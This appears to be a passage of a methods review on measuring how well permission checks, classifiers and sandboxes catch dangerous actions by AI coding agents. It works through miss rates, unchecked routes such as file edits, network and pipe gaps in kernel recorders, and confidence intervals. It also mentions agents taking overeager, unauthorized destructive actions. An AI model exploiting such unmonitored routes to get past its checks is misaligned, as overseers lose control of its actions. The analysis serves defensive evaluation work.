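*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows effects that pass through files. In its test, a script started by an agent wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program on the same computer read it later. Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by an agent's own software, did not connect the later read to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two types of computer. Every run used the same predefined workload, so the result shows that Agent-Warden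 is consistent but not that it captures everything an agent might do.

Neither study calculates the coverage of a permission check, but their records could supply the denominator. A researcher would decide in advance which effects count, find them in the kernel record, and use the gate's log to determine whether the gate received each one. The researcher would also have to add blocked actions from that log, because Agent-Warden records only operations that succeed.

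Kernel recorders also miss some actions. Agent-Warden misses network connections, data passed through pipes and sockets, and some newer or less direct forms of file access. Its labels disappear when the computer restarts and sometimes when memory runs short. AgentSight records network connections, but it monitors only selected system calls. A record of a connection also doesn't show what the request changed inside a remote service.

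These gaps usually make coverage look better than it is. An effect missing from the kernel record is also missing from the denominator, and an effect that is hard to record has probably skipped the gate as well. Agent-Warden can also make coverage look worse than it is. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden marks the parent as influenced by the child, even if the parent never used the child's output, so the record may attribute effects to the agent that the agent did not cause.

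Another way to record effects is to run each command on a trial basis. The system in *Shall We Approve?* takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command there while tracing its system calls, and gives an approver a report of what happened. Network access is off, but the report lists attempted connections and the files the process had read before each one. For the build, the approver would learn about the attempted push before any code left the container. The report would omit anything the script does only after a successful push.

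### Separating unchecked actions from wrong decisions

A dangerous action can get through because it skips the check or because the check wrongly allows it. Suppose an agent attempts *D* dangerous actions and *U* of them skip the check. If nothing else stops them, all *U* go through. The check receives the other *D* − *U* and misses a share *m* of them, so the total number let through is *U* + (*D* − *U*) × *m*. Dividing by *D*, and writing *u* for the unchecked share *U*/*D*, gives the overall miss rate *M*:

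*M* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

With *M* and *m* known, the unchecked share is:

*u* = (*M* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions overall, and the classifier missed 70.3% of those it received. Applying the formula to these published rates gives (0.810 − 0.703) ÷ (1 − 0.703), or about 36%. The published counts confirm this calculation, since 51 of the 142 dangerous actions were edits that skipped the classifier. The 36.8% that Ji and colleagues emphasize is the unchecked share of all state-changing actions, including harmless ones, and it is close to 36% only by coincidence.

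A perfect classifier would therefore still have missed 36% of the dangerous actions. The same counts give a rough idea of what other changes would achieve:

| Change | Dangerous actions let through, of 142 | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 81% |
| Send edits to the classifier | About 100 | 70% |
| Halve the classifier's misses | 83 | 58% |
| Make both changes | About 50 | 35% |
| Perfect classifier, edits still unchecked | 51 | 36% |

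The second and fourth rows assume that the classifier would judge edits as well as it judges commands, which nobody has tested. On this workload, halving the classifier's misses would help more than checking the edits.

The 36% also comes almost entirely from one of the four tasks:

| Task | Dangerous actions | Unchecked | Miss rate of the classifier on the rest | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
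| Deleting stored files | 84 | 49 (58%) | 83% | 93% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 2 (6%) | 50% | 53% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 0 | 77% | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Without the file-deletion task, only 2 of 58 dangerous actions, or 3%, would have gone unchecked, so the 36% does not carry over to other projects.

The formula also shows that the overall miss rate depends on what share of dangerous actions skip the classifier. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for overeager actions covers only the actions its classifier judged. If every dangerous action in a project reached the classifier, the overall miss rate would also be 17%. If 10% of them skipped it, the overall rate would be 25%, and if 36% did, 47%. Nobody has published the unchecked share for ordinary work, so the overall rate for ordinary users is unknown.

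### A claim of complete mediation and its correction

The choice of what to count matters just as much when a designer lists routes instead of observing them. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built a gateway that checks agents' tool calls inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The first version of the paper reported 123 paths from agents to the system, all of them mediated. In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew that claim and published a new count, based on a test program that lists each path and how the system handles it:

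| Type of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The gateway checks 43 of 59 paths, or 73%. Ten of the 16 unchecked paths only read descriptive information or use no protected resource. Without those ten, coverage is 43 of 49, or 88%. Within those 49, coverage is 57% for system calls (8 of 14) and 100% for the other two types. Someone could truthfully quote any of these figures, so the table is more useful than any one of them.

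The six gaps involve fetching data, storing and retrieving it, and exchanging messages. Some of these could carry private information out of a program, so the gaps may matter more than you would expect from only six. Son plans to close them in a later release.

Son's revision also states that the count includes only paths through the system's documented interfaces, not flaws in the kernel or in the software that isolates agents. It adds that for the 20 tools, the test program requested a verdict from the gateway without running the tool, and that all the results come from a single start-up of the system.

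Son's accuracy test shows that a check can intercept every call and still make wrong decisions. The gateway received 101 sample tool calls, which Son had labelled as dangerous or harmless. It let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls (19%) and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones (14%). When Son turned off the layer that uses a language model, the gateway still received every call but let through 27 of the 37 dangerous ones (73%).

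### What small samples can show

Many published miss rates rest on few cases. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For *k* misses in *n* independent cases, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, a common version called the Wilson interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. It did not state the count, but nine is the only whole number that rounds to 17%. The 95% confidence interval for nine in 52 is about 9% to 30%. The count is uncertain because Anthropic's figure for the quick filter alone, 6.6%, does not match any whole number of 52 actions (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs or weighted the cases.

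The false-alarm rate is much more precise. If the 0.4% rate represents about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, the interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. But no interval corrects for how the cases were collected. A larger sample collected the same way as Anthropic's 52 actions would still omit the overeager actions that nobody noticed.

A test in which no attack succeeds still gives an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. When Trajectory Labs tested auto mode, none of its 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded, so the bound for each model is about 0.4%.

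But the 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. A model that recognizes the trick in a scenario will probably recognize it all ten times, so the repetitions add less information than new scenarios would. If the outcome depended entirely on the scenario, the effective sample size would be 72 and the upper bound on the success rate would be about 4%. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between that and the bound for 720 independent attempts, and it applies only to attacks similar to those 72 scenarios.

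*Ajar* handles repeated tests of the same task well. It has 10,471 tests but only 97 tasks, and one mistake in a task's policy can affect every test based on that task. *Ajar* therefore calculates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 97 tasks at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. For auto mode's weighted score of 30%, this gives an interval of 26% to 34%. Ji and colleagues resampled whole prompts for the same reason.

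Scores are also uncertain because results vary between identical runs. When *Ajar* gave auto mode the same calls again, 4% to 5% of the verdicts changed, although the overall score hardly moved. For another defense, AC4A, the score ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three identical runs. A single run could therefore rank two defenses with similar scores in the wrong order.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) sets a good example by reporting no false alarms in 10,000 samples together with an upper bound of 0.04% on the false alarm rate. It also states that the test used the kind of input the gate was designed for, so the result cannot show how the gate would handle other kinds. The samples came from templates, and if many are nearly alike, the bound has the same weakness as the 720 attempts.

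### An interception rate of 100%

Rashidi's survey reports that a sandbox intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in the sandbox's own evaluation. The figure comes from Boyang Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025). The sandbox runs commands on a safe list, blocks those on a denylist, and takes a snapshot of the files before running any other command. If a command in this last group fails, the sandbox restores the snapshot.

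The 100% means that the system blocked all 20 attempts to run commands on the denylist. The test shows that the denylist worked as programmed, but not what share of dangerous commands it includes. Most of the real denylists that Chen and Lin studied would probably also score 100% on the commands they include.

A destructive command that is not on the list would go into the third group. The system restores the files only if the command reports an error, so it would not undo an unwanted deletion that finished normally. Yan also notes that restoring files cannot undo a request to an outside service. Neither case lowers the interception rate, because neither is in its denominator.

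The sample is small even for listed commands. If the 20 attempts were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Five of the test suite's ten scenarios were adversarial, and some of those five involved syntax errors or conflicting software packages. Counting the five scenarios instead of the 20 attempts raises the bound to 45%. Both bounds are probably too high for a fixed list, because a program that compares text with a list returns the same result every time. The commands that the test left out are a larger source of uncertainty.

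*LEANGUARD* (2026) also reports a perfect result relative to its own rules. It checks tool calls against a formal policy, and no call that the policy denied ran in its tests. This shows that the enforcement point worked, but not that the policy prohibits everything dangerous. Without the guard, at least 33 calls that the policy forbids ran and changed something, so the guard had real violations to prevent. With the guard, agents that received feedback about refusals completed 70.9% of their tasks, compared with 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

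### What to report

To interpret a miss rate or a coverage figure, readers need to know which software version was tested, because these products change quickly. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 in July 2026, and by the time Anthropic published the results in August, OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer. Readers also need to know who chose the test cases and for what purpose. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which tuned its attacks against an older Claude model.

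The test by Ji and colleagues provides most of what a reader needs:

| What to report | Entry for the test by Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Routes included and excluded | Commands and file edits that change something; no separate count of the programs that a command starts |
| Source of ground truth | A fixed rule for which targets the user authorized, applied by Claude Opus; a person checked 50 labels and agreed with 44 |
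| Unit | One state-changing action: 142 dangerous, 111 harmless |
| Miss rate and interval | 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% |
| False alarms | 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) |
| Software version | Auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, April 2026 |
| Who chose the cases | The researchers, who made the requests ambiguous on purpose |
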